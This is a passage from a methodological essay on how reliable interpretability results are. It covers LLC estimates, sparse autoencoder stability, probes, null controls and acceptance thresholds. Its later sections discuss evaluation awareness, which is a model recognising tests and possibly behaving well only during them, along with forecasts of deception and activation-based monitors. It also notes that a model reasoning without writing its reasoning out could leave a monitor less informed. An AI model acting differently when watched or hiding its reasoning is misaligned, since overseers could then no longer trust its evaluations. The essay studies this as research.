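Completing the square turns the exponent into $-\frac{\gamma}{2}\big\|x+\frac{n\beta}{\gamma}g\big\|^2$ plus a constant. The draws therefore follow a normal distribution centred at $-\frac{n\beta}{\gamma}g$, with a variance of $1/\gamma$ in every direction. The change in loss, $g\cdot x$, has a mean of $-n\beta\|g\|^2/\gamma$ and a variance of $\|g\|^2/\gamma$. The usual estimator multiplies the mean by $n\beta$, and the variance-based one multiplies the variance by $(n\beta)^2$:

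$$\hat\lambda_{\text{mean}}=-\frac{(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma},\qquad \hat\lambda_{\text{var}}=+\frac{(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma}$$

The two estimates have the same size and opposite signs. With $n\beta=1{,}000$, $\gamma=100$ and a slope of 0.1, they are −100 and +100. With 1,000 independent draws, the mean-based estimate of −100 has a standard error of only 0.3. More draws would shrink that error further, and R-hat would approach 1. Yet neither number is an LLC, because $w^*$ is not a minimum and the loss has no curvature to measure. Doubling $\gamma$ would reveal the problem, because it halves both estimates.

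Cai's digit networks behaved similarly early in training. At epoch 1, the mean-based estimate was strongly negative and the noise-corrected variance was positive. For both, the standard deviation across the five networks was at most a tenth of the size of the average, so each estimator gave consistent results across networks. The average mean-based estimate stayed negative until epoch 8. Real losses also curve. In Cai's general formula, this curvature weakens the slope's effect on the variance more than on the mean, so the two estimates can differ in size.

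SAEs can share a bias towards common features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. This bias comes from the training objective, since a rare feature does little to reduce the average error, so a new seed would not remove it. Ten SAEs that all lack a feature for some rare topic are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one.

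A distorted dictionary may have a lower training loss than the true one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise an SAE's loss if almost every input contains only one of them, the dictionary is large enough, and the features do not point in similar directions. When several features are active together, the dictionary with the lowest loss may shrink some features or omit them entirely. More thorough training could then bring every run closer to the same distorted dictionary.

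Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still give plausible but unfaithful explanations. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models with part of each SAE fixed at random values or held close to them. In one version, every dictionary direction was frozen at random values. The constrained SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). If two runs used the same frozen directions, their dictionaries would agree perfectly even though neither had learned any directions from the model.

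Probes have a related problem with correlated cues. Suppose the true statements in a dataset are usually longer than the false ones, and length alone gives the right label 90% of the time. A probe that detects length will score about 90% under every seed, because a new seed only reshuffles the same statements. On a dataset where length and truth are unrelated, it will score 50%. To check whether the model uses what a probe detects, researchers can use amnesic probing, one of the responses that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites. They remove the information from the activations and test whether the model's behaviour changes.

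### Untrained models as controls

A null control runs the same analysis where there is nothing to find. It estimates how often a false result would pass the test, and the lower that rate is, the stronger the evidence agreement provides.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to automatic descriptions of SAE features. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They trained SAEs on these models and scored descriptions of 100 features from each. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores overlapped with those for the trained version. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

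In another control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual representation, so that the same word looked different every time. The scores then fell to near chance, which means the scoring method was not simply too generous.

Descriptions of features from a random network may be accurate. Such a network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find features that respond to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were mostly of this kind at every depth, whereas those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A high score can therefore mean that a description is correct without showing that the model learned anything.

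Stability did distinguish the trained GPT-2 from a copy with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on both with the same settings. The trained model had a large share of stable features across a wide range of cosine cutoffs. In the random model, that share collapsed and unstable features dominated, even though descriptions of the features could still score highly. This SAE method therefore doesn't produce a large share of stable features from every network that processes text. Training changed GPT-2's activations in a way that made the features repeat.

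This control cannot show that a stable feature has the right description or that the model uses it. It also misses errors that arise only in trained models. For example, a trained model may represent sentence length more clearly than a random one, so a probe that detects length instead of truth could score well above the control. The collapse also doesn't prove that random networks have no structure, since the SAEs may divide it up differently each time.

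For probes, stability is a much weaker test, because a probe on a random network can beat chance under every seed. The gap in probe performance between the trained and random networks is more informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this comparison removes some false discoveries and greatly shrinks many of the remaining effects. But it calls the comparison "a low bar" and suggests other controls, such as randomising one block of the network, randomly rotating the activations or using a partly trained checkpoint. Randomising one block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

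### Naming what should be stable

The original argument fails because "a result" can mean a direction, a subspace, a score or a ranking, and these can differ in stability within one analysis. A corrected version names the object first:

1. State which object the claim is about, and which changes to the analysis should leave it the same.
2. Disagreement about that object counts against the claim to the extent that the method would have found the same object every time if the claim were true. Tests on data with known answers can estimate how often it would.
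3. Agreement about that object supports the claim to the extent that a false result would have failed to repeat. Null controls can help to estimate this, and a different method may expose errors that every rerun shares.

| Claim | What reruns should agree on | What may differ | An error all reruns could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This feature represents a concept | Its direction and the inputs that activate it | Its position in the dictionary | A plausible but wrong description |
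| The model stores spelling information in this region | The subspace | The directions within it | The model never uses the information |
| The activations reveal whether a statement is true | Scores on new kinds of statements | The probe's weights | A cue that accompanies truth in all the data |
| These components carry out the task | The effect of switching them off | The exact list of edges | A redundant pathway that no run tested |
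| The LLC rose between two checkpoints | The direction of the change | The exact values | A slope in the loss |

Under this version, the unstable features of GPT-2 are not evidence for individual concepts, because their directions rarely reappear across training runs. They can still support a claim about the region they span, if that claim doesn't depend on which directions a particular SAE learned.

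## Choosing a threshold to fit the claim

An acceptance gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that a result must satisfy before anyone uses it to support a claim. In 2026, researchers proposed several such rules for analyses of neural networks, with very different cutoffs. Some variation is unavoidable because an LLC estimate and an SAE feature can go wrong in different ways. But most cutoffs come from earlier papers or have no stated reason, and few depend on what the researcher wants to claim.

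### The published gates

*Dead-Direction Signatures* requires LLC estimates to have an R-hat of at most 1.10 and an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 25 per chain. Each estimate uses four chains of 1,100 steps. After 100 steps of burn-in, the researchers keep every tenth draw, or 100 per chain. They test 25 combinations of step size and localisation strength, discard those that fail, and choose the one with the least variable estimates. They then repeat the estimate with about nine times as many steps to check that it has settled. The paper treats settings that fail as not "paper-claimable", so it makes no claims about the size of the LLC from an older set of runs with 30 seeds that used such settings.

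The ESS requirement is usually stricter than the R-hat limit. Four chains with an ESS of 25 each have a total ESS of 100, which corresponds to an R-hat of about 1.02 by the earlier formula. An R-hat limit of 1.10 alone would allow a total ESS of about 19. The R-hat limit matters mainly when the chains disagree in a way that does not show up in the correlations within each chain.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for automatic explanation scores. A researcher repeats the scoring several times while changing one arbitrary choice, by default the random draw of example texts. To pass, a score needs an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.5, and its lists of best features must overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They also provide a checklist of what to report: the text collection, how the examples were selected, the number of draws, the explainer model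 and at least one stability measure. In their experiments, all four scores failed the default check on both models because no ICC across random draws was above 0.35.

The overlap test is weak for short lists. With 250 features and lists of ten, a single shared feature is enough to pass, and two random lists would share at least one about a third of the time. Someone who compares only two runs could therefore easily pass by luck.

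In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looks for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. When a word appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the word that followed it the first time. Xu counts a head as part of the circuit if it gives that following word at least 50 times the attention it would give if it spread its attention evenly. Xu then switches off the chosen heads and compares the effect with that of switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers. If switching off the random heads has a large or counter-intuitive effect, Xu recommends at least five seeds, but otherwise considers one adequate.

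In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) judge how closely their results match a prediction by comparing the mismatch with the differences between the programs they study. They estimate susceptibilities for 38,019 small programs that accept or reject a string of symbols. Their theory predicts that certain relabellings of a program will move it to a mirror-image position on a map of all the programs. For the two relabellings they tested, the median distances between the predicted and actual positions were 0.06 and 0.07. The median distance between two random programs was 1.42, about twenty times as large.

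| Source | Quantity | Cutoff | Reason given | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dead-Direction Signatures* | Agreement and effective size of LLC chains | R-hat at most 1.10, ESS at least 25 per chain | None | Not "paper-claimable" |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | ICC of explanation scores | At least 0.5 | A guideline for reliability studies | Avoid comparisons between papers, or make them with caution |
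| Van der Ben and colleagues | Overlap of the best features | At least twice chance | Earlier work on feature selection | Treat the selected features with caution |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Cosine similarity of two SAE features | At least 0.7 | An earlier SAE study | The features do not match |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Reappearance rate of a feature | At least 95% | None | The feature does not count as stable |
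| Xu | Attention to the right word | At least 50 times an even spread | The effect of switching heads off | The head stays out of the circuit |
| Xu | Seeds for the random control | At least five if its effect is large or counter-intuitive | None | None stated |
| Snikkers and colleagues | Distance between predicted and actual positions | No fixed cutoff | Comparison with random pairs of programs | None stated |

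Only two of these standards come from measurements of the systems under study. Xu derived the ratio of 50 from Pythia 410M, where switching off every head above it reduced accuracy on the copying task to zero. Xu then checked the cutoff on three models with about a billion active parameters, where it captured 94%, 95% and 100% of the effect. This check is rough because the models rarely solved the task even before any heads were switched off. One had a baseline accuracy of 1%, or 20 correct answers on 2,000 test sequences, so a single answer is 5% of the effect. The other measured standard is the distance between random programs, which shows how large an error would have to be to make one program look like another.

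The rest are conventions. The R-hat limit of 1.10 matches the old textbook value. The ICC cutoff comes from a 2016 guideline by Terry Koo and Mae Li in a chiropractic journal, which was not written for language models. Using five seeds is also a convention, and it gives five random sets of heads to compare with the chosen set. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, they would still have the largest effect of the six sets one time in six. To reduce that to one in twenty, Xu would need 19 random sets. Fewer can be convincing when the gap is very large. In one small model, switching off four heads reduced accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while switching off four random heads in the same layer changed almost nothing.

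### Letting the claim set the precision

Suppose a researcher estimates the LLC at two checkpoints, using four chains for each, and gets means of 11 and 12. Each mean has a standard error of 0.41, as in the worked example on R-hat. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.41^2+0.41^2}\approx0.58$$

The difference of 1 is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. With so few chains, a difference must exceed about 2.4 standard errors to pass the usual 95% test, so this is not good evidence that the LLC rose. With twelve chains per checkpoint, the standard error of each mean falls to 0.24 and that of the difference to 0.33. The same difference is then about 3 standard errors, which is above the new threshold of about 2.1.

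This improvement would barely change R-hat. It was about 1.08 in the worked example and would stay near that value with more chains of the same length, because each chain would be no more precise than before. With a limit of 1.10, the four-chain comparison passes even though it is not precise enough for the claim. The twelve-chain comparison is precise enough but fails a limit of 1.01. That failure still matters, because chains that all stop too early share an error. Running the chains longer reduces this error, but adding more of them does not.

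Other claims about the same checkpoints need much more or much less sampling. If the means were 11 and 20, four chains per checkpoint would separate them by more than 15 standard errors. To report the rise from 11 to 12 as 1 ± 0.2 with 95% confidence, the researcher would need about 130 chains per checkpoint. Reusing the same random numbers at both checkpoints might reduce the number of chains needed. If the paired errors had a correlation of 0.5, half as many chains would give the same precision. The researcher would then need to calculate the standard error from the paired differences, since the formula above assumes independent errors.

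The number of reruns needed for an SAE feature also depends on the claim. A researcher might claim that a feature reappears in more than 95% of retrained SAEs. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the feature would reappear in all of $n$ independent reruns with probability $0.95^n$. This probability is 0.051 for 58 reruns and 0.048 for 59, so the feature must reappear in 59 out of 59 reruns for the researcher to be 95% confident that the rate exceeds 95%. If it fails to reappear once, the researcher needs 92 reappearances in 93 reruns.

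| Claimed reappearance rate | Reruns needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 |
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |

Studies with only a few seeds support much weaker claims about individual features. Lim and colleagues required a feature to match in two out of two reruns, which gives 95% confidence only that its match rate is above 22%. Eight matches in eight reruns would raise that lower bound to 69%.

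Gerasimov and colleagues compare each feature with 95 other SAEs, so their rule requires at least 91 matches. A feature with a true rate of exactly 95% would pass about half the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would pass about 3% of the time. Being 95% confident about one particular feature would require 94 matches. Their looser rule is reasonable for estimating what share of a dictionary is stable, because features just above and just below the boundary produce errors in opposite directions.

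These calculations apply to a feature that the researcher chose before seeing the reruns. Someone who retrains 59 SAEs and then lists every feature that appeared in all of them will include some that did so by chance. If 1,000 features each had a true recurrence rate of exactly 95%, about 48 of them would be on the list.

### What different claims need

A claim that something exists needs a result that noise or a suitable control would rarely produce, but it may not need a precise estimate. Snikkers and colleagues made such a claim about their susceptibility matrices. Their theory predicts that, in programs of one type, certain blocks of the matrix contain at most two independent patterns. Many other programs had blocks with more than two, but sampling noise can also add patterns, so they measured the strength of the third pattern. Its median strength was 52% of the strongest pattern's, and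 it exceeded 10% in 99% of these blocks, far more than they would expect from noise. A count alone would have been weaker evidence, because their cutoff for counting a pattern was far below the sampling error.

Rankings depend on the gaps between neighbouring items. *Dead-Direction Signatures* reports estimates for 14 small networks whose true coefficients range from 9 to 25, using two sets of settings that passed the same gate. With settings tuned to match the known answers, the estimates averaged 99% of the true values, but their rank correlation with those values was only 0.717. With localisation 60 times as strong, the rank correlation was 0.978.

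The paper attributes the low rank correlation to near-ties, in which errors of less than 1% can swap neighbours. But apart from one exact tie, the true values it reports are at least 2% apart, and one estimate was only 61% of the true value, so larger errors must have caused much of the reshuffling. When neighbouring values are this close, reporting groups is safer than reporting an exact order.

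An estimator used to rank networks should also outperform a simple alternative. In the same 14 networks, multiplying the width of the hidden layer by the rank of the task, which requires no sampling, gave a correlation of 0.991 with the true coefficients. The LLC's correlation of 0.978 shows that the estimator can order these networks, but not that it provides information a much simpler calculation would miss.

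Claims about size need a check for systematic error as well as a small standard error. An estimate of 11 ± 0.1 is useless as a measure of the LLC if doubling the localisation strength changes it to 6. Researchers can still use such estimates to compare checkpoints if localisation has a similar effect at each one. The best evidence for an actual value is that the method is accurate on similar networks whose LLC is known, and that the estimate stays the same across reasonable settings.

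For a claim about change over time, the right cutoff depends on whether the researcher chose the checkpoints in advance. Pythia models have 154 public checkpoints, which gives 153 differences between neighbours. If the LLC never changed, about seven of these would exceed two standard errors by chance. Keeping the chance of any false jump below 5% would require a cutoff of about 3.6 standard errors. A researcher who predicted the timing from a separate measurement, such as the model's accuracy on a task, could use the ordinary cutoff of two. Claims about order need less precision when the events are far apart, as the first successes of the sentiment and moral probes were in Reblitz-Richardson's study.

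A claim that something is absent is the hardest to establish, because the researcher must know how often the method would find it if it were there. The researcher can estimate this by planting a known example. If the method recovers the example in 90% of runs, two independent failures to find the real target are enough to reject its presence at the 95% level. If the method recovers the example in only 25% of runs, eleven failures are needed. These thresholds don't hold if every run has the same blind spot, such as a bias against rare features.

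The chosen measure must also be able to detect a difference. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned a model on three kinds of text and found almost identical probe accuracies of 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750. Adding noise to the activations revealed a difference that accuracy did not show. Probes for the model trained on repeated moral statements failed at an average noise level of 5.63, compared with 6.94 and 7.38 for the other two.

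### Objections to gates

The most common objection is that the reruns take too much compute. For SAEs, the same 59 training runs can test every feature in the dictionary, not just one. Researchers can also stop early, since a feature with a true rate of 50% will miss at least one of the first five reruns 97% of the time. For LLC estimates, the compute needed depends heavily on the model. *Dead-Direction Signatures* reports about 25 seconds per estimate for its small networks and five minutes for a larger language model, so dozens of extra chains would be practical there but perhaps not for a model with billions of parameters. A researcher who doesn't have the compute for the reruns can still publish the result with a weaker claim.

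A strict threshold can also exclude rare but important features, since these tend to reappear less often. Researchers can avoid discarding them by using a low cutoff to decide what to investigate and a high one to decide what to assert. Xu shortlists attention heads with a ratio of at least 2 but counts only those above 50 as members of the circuit. The shortlist contained between 21% and 38% of the heads in five models and included every head with a ratio of at least 10. Researchers could then investigate a rare feature by retraining SAEs on data with more examples of its topic, which would show whether the feature is unstable or merely rare in the original data.

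*Acceptance Cards* (2026) proposes a similar separation for claims that a fine-tuning method reduces the gap between a model's behaviour on prompts that look like a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. To support the full claim, a method must reduce the gap by more than sampling error, do so again on questions about new subjects, change the weights in the way its designers claim, and work on a second task. A method that fails one of these tests may still support a weaker claim. The paper's labels distinguish between near misses, missing evidence and cases where a test cannot apply. These distinctions matter because, although none of the 46 cases passed all four tests, only one had results for all four.

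Agreement between seeds should not replace the other tests. For example, the closest candidate reduced the gap by 15.6 percentage points on the original 48 questions in the representative run. On 300 new questions, three seeds gave reductions of 5.2, 5.4 and 4.7 points. These agree to within a point, but all three failed the test for new subjects, which in the first case required a reduction of more than 7.4 points. All three seeds used the same 300 questions, so their agreement does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

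Many cutoffs are arbitrary, but fixing one still prevents a researcher from moving it after seeing the result. The researcher can also test whether its exact position matters. *Acceptance Cards* set one cutoff at 0.6 after measuring two reference cases, one on each side. Moving it anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7 did not change the main verdicts. If a small move does reverse a conclusion, the result is borderline, and readers need the measured value more than the verdict. Reporting that value also lets readers apply a different cutoff for a different claim.

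Estimates can also pass a stability gate because the sampler barely moves, and researchers may favour such a sampler if they choose the settings with the lowest variance. *Dead-Direction Signatures* reports this problem in 24 networks with three layers of linear weights. Theory gives a coefficient of 200 for nearly all of the networks that could represent their target. With one setting for all the networks, the estimates ranged from about 3.7 to 6.7. Choosing the least variable setting separately for each network lowered the range to 0.014 to 0.081. The paper attributes these lower values to localisation that was too strong.

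It instead attributes the larger estimates to the fact that 200 is the coefficient for the whole parameter space, while the LLC describes one trained model. This cannot explain the gap, because the coefficient for the whole space is the lowest found at any optimal setting, so the LLC at an optimum should be at least 200. Strong localisation is a more likely cause there too.

Running the chains for longer does not reliably expose this problem, because a tightly held chain can settle quickly on a value that is far too low. In another calibration, the estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.50, but 22 of the 24 networks passed the check with nine times as many steps. Researchers should therefore reject settings that give high variance, but should not use variance to choose between the rest. They can instead compare accuracy on networks with known answers, or check how the estimate changes when they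 weaken the localisation. The order of the 24 networks was the same under all three calibrations, so a claim about their ranking would have held even with settings that made the estimated sizes badly wrong.

### Fixing the gate in advance

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) tested whether longer written reasoning makes language models less accurate on questions without a settled answer. Bogdan preregistered the study, publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. To support the hypothesis, the estimated effect had to be harmful with a probability above 0.95, and the loss of accuracy had to exceed six percentage points. A probability above 0.95 in the opposite direction would have counted as a refutation. The study examined behaviour rather than a model's internals, but its criteria would suit many interpretability claims.

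Bogdan collected 7,875 responses from seven models. The probability of a harmful effect was 1.00 to two decimal places, and the estimated loss was 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. Even the lower end exceeds the six-point requirement. The result supports a claim about the models as a group, but not about each one, since the effect was absent or reversed in the two weakest. Bogdan had changed the gate before collecting data. It originally required the harmful effect to be larger than the general effect of longer reasoning, and the study still reports that comparison.

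Requiring a minimum size as well as a high probability avoids a common weakness of statistical tests. With enough data, a loss of 0.1 points could be almost certain and still too small to matter. LLC studies could likewise require, for example, a probability above 0.95 that the coefficient rose and an estimated rise of at least 1. They would need to base the minimum on the differences that matter for the claim, as Snikkers and colleagues did with the distances between programs.

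The sampling must be precise enough to show whether the probability is above the cutoff. Researchers usually estimate this kind of probability as the share of draws in which the effect has the predicted direction. With an effective sample size (ESS) of 400, an estimate near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.011. A result of 0.96 would then be within one standard error of the 0.95 cutoff, and another run could easily fall below it. A result of 0.999 would be well clear of the cutoff even with far fewer draws, provided the chains had explored the right distribution.

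The plan should also say what happens if the chains miss the R-hat limit. Suppose the limit is 1.01 for four chains, and the first run gives 1.013. Raising the limit at that point would make it meaningless. Lengthening the chains is better, because that decision depends on whether the chains agree and not on whether the result favours the hypothesis. By the earlier formula, an R-hat of 1.013 corresponds to an ESS of about 153, compared with 199 for 1.01, so about 30% more draws should be enough. The researcher should report the R-hat values and estimates from both runs. The length of the extension is also best set in advance, because R-hat fluctuates as draws accumulate, and someone who checks it constantly and stops at the first value below 1.01 will pass too easily.

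A threshold can be fixed in advance and still be poorly chosen. Uyar's *What Survives Control Calibration?* describes a rule for deciding whether a simple algorithm explains what a network does. The rule scores each explanation by its length plus the length of the corrections it needs, so short explanations that predict well score low. To pass, an explanation must score within 0.01 bits per example of the best candidate. It must also beat deliberately spurious explanations of similar complexity, both on held-out data and on a different kind of data.

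Uyar applied the rule to an artificial system with a known algorithm, a small trained transformer and GPT-2 small, planning 120 candidate explanations for each. No candidate passed. In the artificial system, even the true algorithm failed, because it only tied with the spurious explanations. In all three systems, the candidate with the best score was outside the range of complexity where Uyar had enough spurious explanations for a comparison. The closest candidate inside that range was between 0.066 and 2.008 bits per example behind, and the rule allowed a gap of only 0.01. No candidate could therefore have passed, however well it compared with the spurious explanations.

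The combination of requirements was at fault, and a small trial with the planted algorithm would have revealed this before Uyar settled on the rule. Such a trial should use cases with known answers, which the researcher then excludes from the main study. It should include false explanations as well as true ones, because loosening a rule until the true explanation passes may also let false ones through. Uyar recommends reporting how many candidates were eligible separately from how many failed. For GPT-2 small, 28 of the 120 planned candidates never received a score. Most of these were among the more complex explanations, so the negative result is weaker evidence about that group.

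## Weakly supported results in safety arguments

Over-reading means using a result for a stronger claim than its reruns support. It can happen gradually, as when researchers publish a finding with a hedge such as "this suggests" and a later summary drops the hedge. Someone then uses the summary as a premise in a system card, a research agenda or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of interpretability.

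Few examples of weakly supported results being used in safety arguments are documented from start to finish. The clearest one begins with probes on a single model and ends with a forecast about deception, but it comes from a research paper rather than a safety case.

### From one model to a scaling law

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, matters for safety because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, "suggesting that current models internally represent this distinction". This claim about representation is cautiously worded, but it generalises from one model to "current models".

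Two months later, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that earlier work had "demonstrated" evaluation awareness in a single 70B model. They also cited that work as showing that larger models increasingly detect tests, which a study of one model cannot show. After probing 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, they reported a power law linking model size to probe performance and concluded that it "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models".

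Chaudhary and colleagues report no repeat runs, but a new seed would have changed nothing, because each probe direction is the difference between the mean activations for test and deployment prompts and has no random starting weights. The choice of prompts, models and layer can still affect the result. For each model, they plotted the layer whose AUC was furthest from 0.5. With 400 test items, the best of 20 independent useless probes would have an AUC about 0.06 away from 0.5 on average, and the best of 80 about 0.08. Larger models usually have more layers, so choosing the layer this way slightly favours them, though probably by too little to create a strong trend.

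The choice of models is a bigger problem. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen models because of "anomalous awareness patterns", which they linked to reports that these models had been trained on benchmark data. In their appendix, Qwen's scores did not rise with model size. Of the four families they kept, only Gemma has more than two listed sizes.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied much the same method to 11 models. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment. Guessing would give 0.5 in each of the last two columns.

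| Family | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUC at the best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.56, 0.49, 0.48, 0.59, 0.62, 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.61, 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.51, 0.52 |

As model size increases, probe performance fluctuates in Qwen and falls steadily in Gemma. With 400 items, an AUC near 0.75 has a sampling error of about 0.025, so chance is unlikely to explain the 0.10 drop between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the benchmark and found none. These results contradict a universal power law, but they do not refute the trend in the original models, because Manek used different generations of Gemma and Llama.

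The forecast about deception has even less support. The smallest Llama model had the highest probe score in the table but did no better than guessing when asked to identify tests, although only 60% of its answers were usable. If a probe score doesn't predict whether a model can identify a test, it is a poor basis for predicting whether the model will deceive its testers.

The probe may also detect a prompt's format rather than whether it is a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from chat prompts. When a language model rewrote the chat prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. The figure was between 94.3% and 94.6% at every layer in the results table, so the error was stable. Training on both formats for both kinds of prompt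 reduced the figure to 7.2%.

Devbunova tested that improvement on only one model, with one seed, and took the informal "test" prompts from the opening lines of a single dialogue collection. The better probe may have learned only to recognise that collection. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) partly answers the format objection with a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. However, the test version of a prompt may explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe could be responding to those words.

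Devbunova's probes labelled none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that their probes classified current safety evaluations correctly. Devbunova's result is very weak evidence that the smaller model does not recognise safety tests, because the standard probe had also missed every informal test prompt. Devbunova concludes only that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors.

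### The hope for a complete list of concepts

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list everything a model represents, so that they could check the list for dangerous concepts. This plan is known as enumerative safety. Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in a forum discussion that "many people (maybe most?)" had been excited about SAEs as a step towards it. The plan requires a complete list, because a search for "deception" in an incomplete one may find nothing even if the model represents deception.

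Paulo and Belrose trained their largest SAE twice, and the two versions shared only 30% of their features, so at most one of them could be the correct list of the model's concepts.

The discussion followed *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They wrote that current SAEs are far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and that such a set may not exist. Their experiment tested the usefulness of SAEs rather than their stability. They trained probes to detect harmful intent, then tested them on unseen jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Probes restricted to a few SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes. The team became less interested in improving SAEs and turned to other research.

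Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, so the experiment did not test completeness. A member of the team replied that they had also based their decision on other failed applications and on known flaws such as missing features. The objection is sound, and the disagreement between seeds is better evidence about completeness than the probing result. This is only partly a case of over-reading, because completeness was mostly a hope that guided research and nobody had published it as a conclusion.

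### The LLC as a sign of new circuits

Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in the LLC to divide a model's training into stages. A stronger claim would be that a change in the LLC shows that a circuit has formed. In 2026, one researcher tested this claim on a toy network and described the results in a forum post. The post does not quote anyone making the claim in that form.

The network compresses several features into two dimensions. In the textbook pattern, the effective rank of its weights stays near 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 seeds followed this pattern, and with so few runs, the true share could be from about 9% to 49%. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

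The researcher then changed the sparsity of the features from 0.7 to 0.3. At 0.3 the network kept exactly two features and no transition occurred, yet the LLC drifted about three times as much as before. A change in the LLC is therefore weak evidence that a circuit has formed, because the LLC can change just as much when none has formed.

The post goes too far in concluding that this "outright falsifies" the link between LLC drift and circuits. The experiment refutes the claim that every large change marks a new circuit, but a new circuit may still change the LLC, as the runs with a clean jump suggest. Changing the sparsity also changes the task and the loss, so the total drift can't be compared directly between the two settings. The low share of textbook runs reflects how this network trains. It is not evidence against the LLC, because the other runs have no jump for it to track.

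The evidence also comes from one author and one very small network. The post gives no R-hat values or sampler settings, so some of the drift could come from the sampler. Its advice is still sensible. It recommends using the LLC to confirm other measurements, such as the rank of the weights, and repeating the training with several seeds.

### Claims about what a model believed

Anthropic now uses interpretability in its everyday safety work. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could affect safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which could make the text it does write less informative to a monitor. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but Lindsey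 writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers report that, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases "where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". They checked their findings with independent methods.

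In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools of this kind help explain behaviour that arises naturally. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

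The researchers then gave an AI agent the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every 95% interval included zero. The result was similar for a second target model and for agents from two other developers. The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were often already visible in the transcript. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link in only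 0.6% of cases.

Random variation in the responses is unlikely to explain this. The difference between two rates, each measured on 30 responses, has a standard error of at most 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15. They also repeated the edits and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that did not reproduce.

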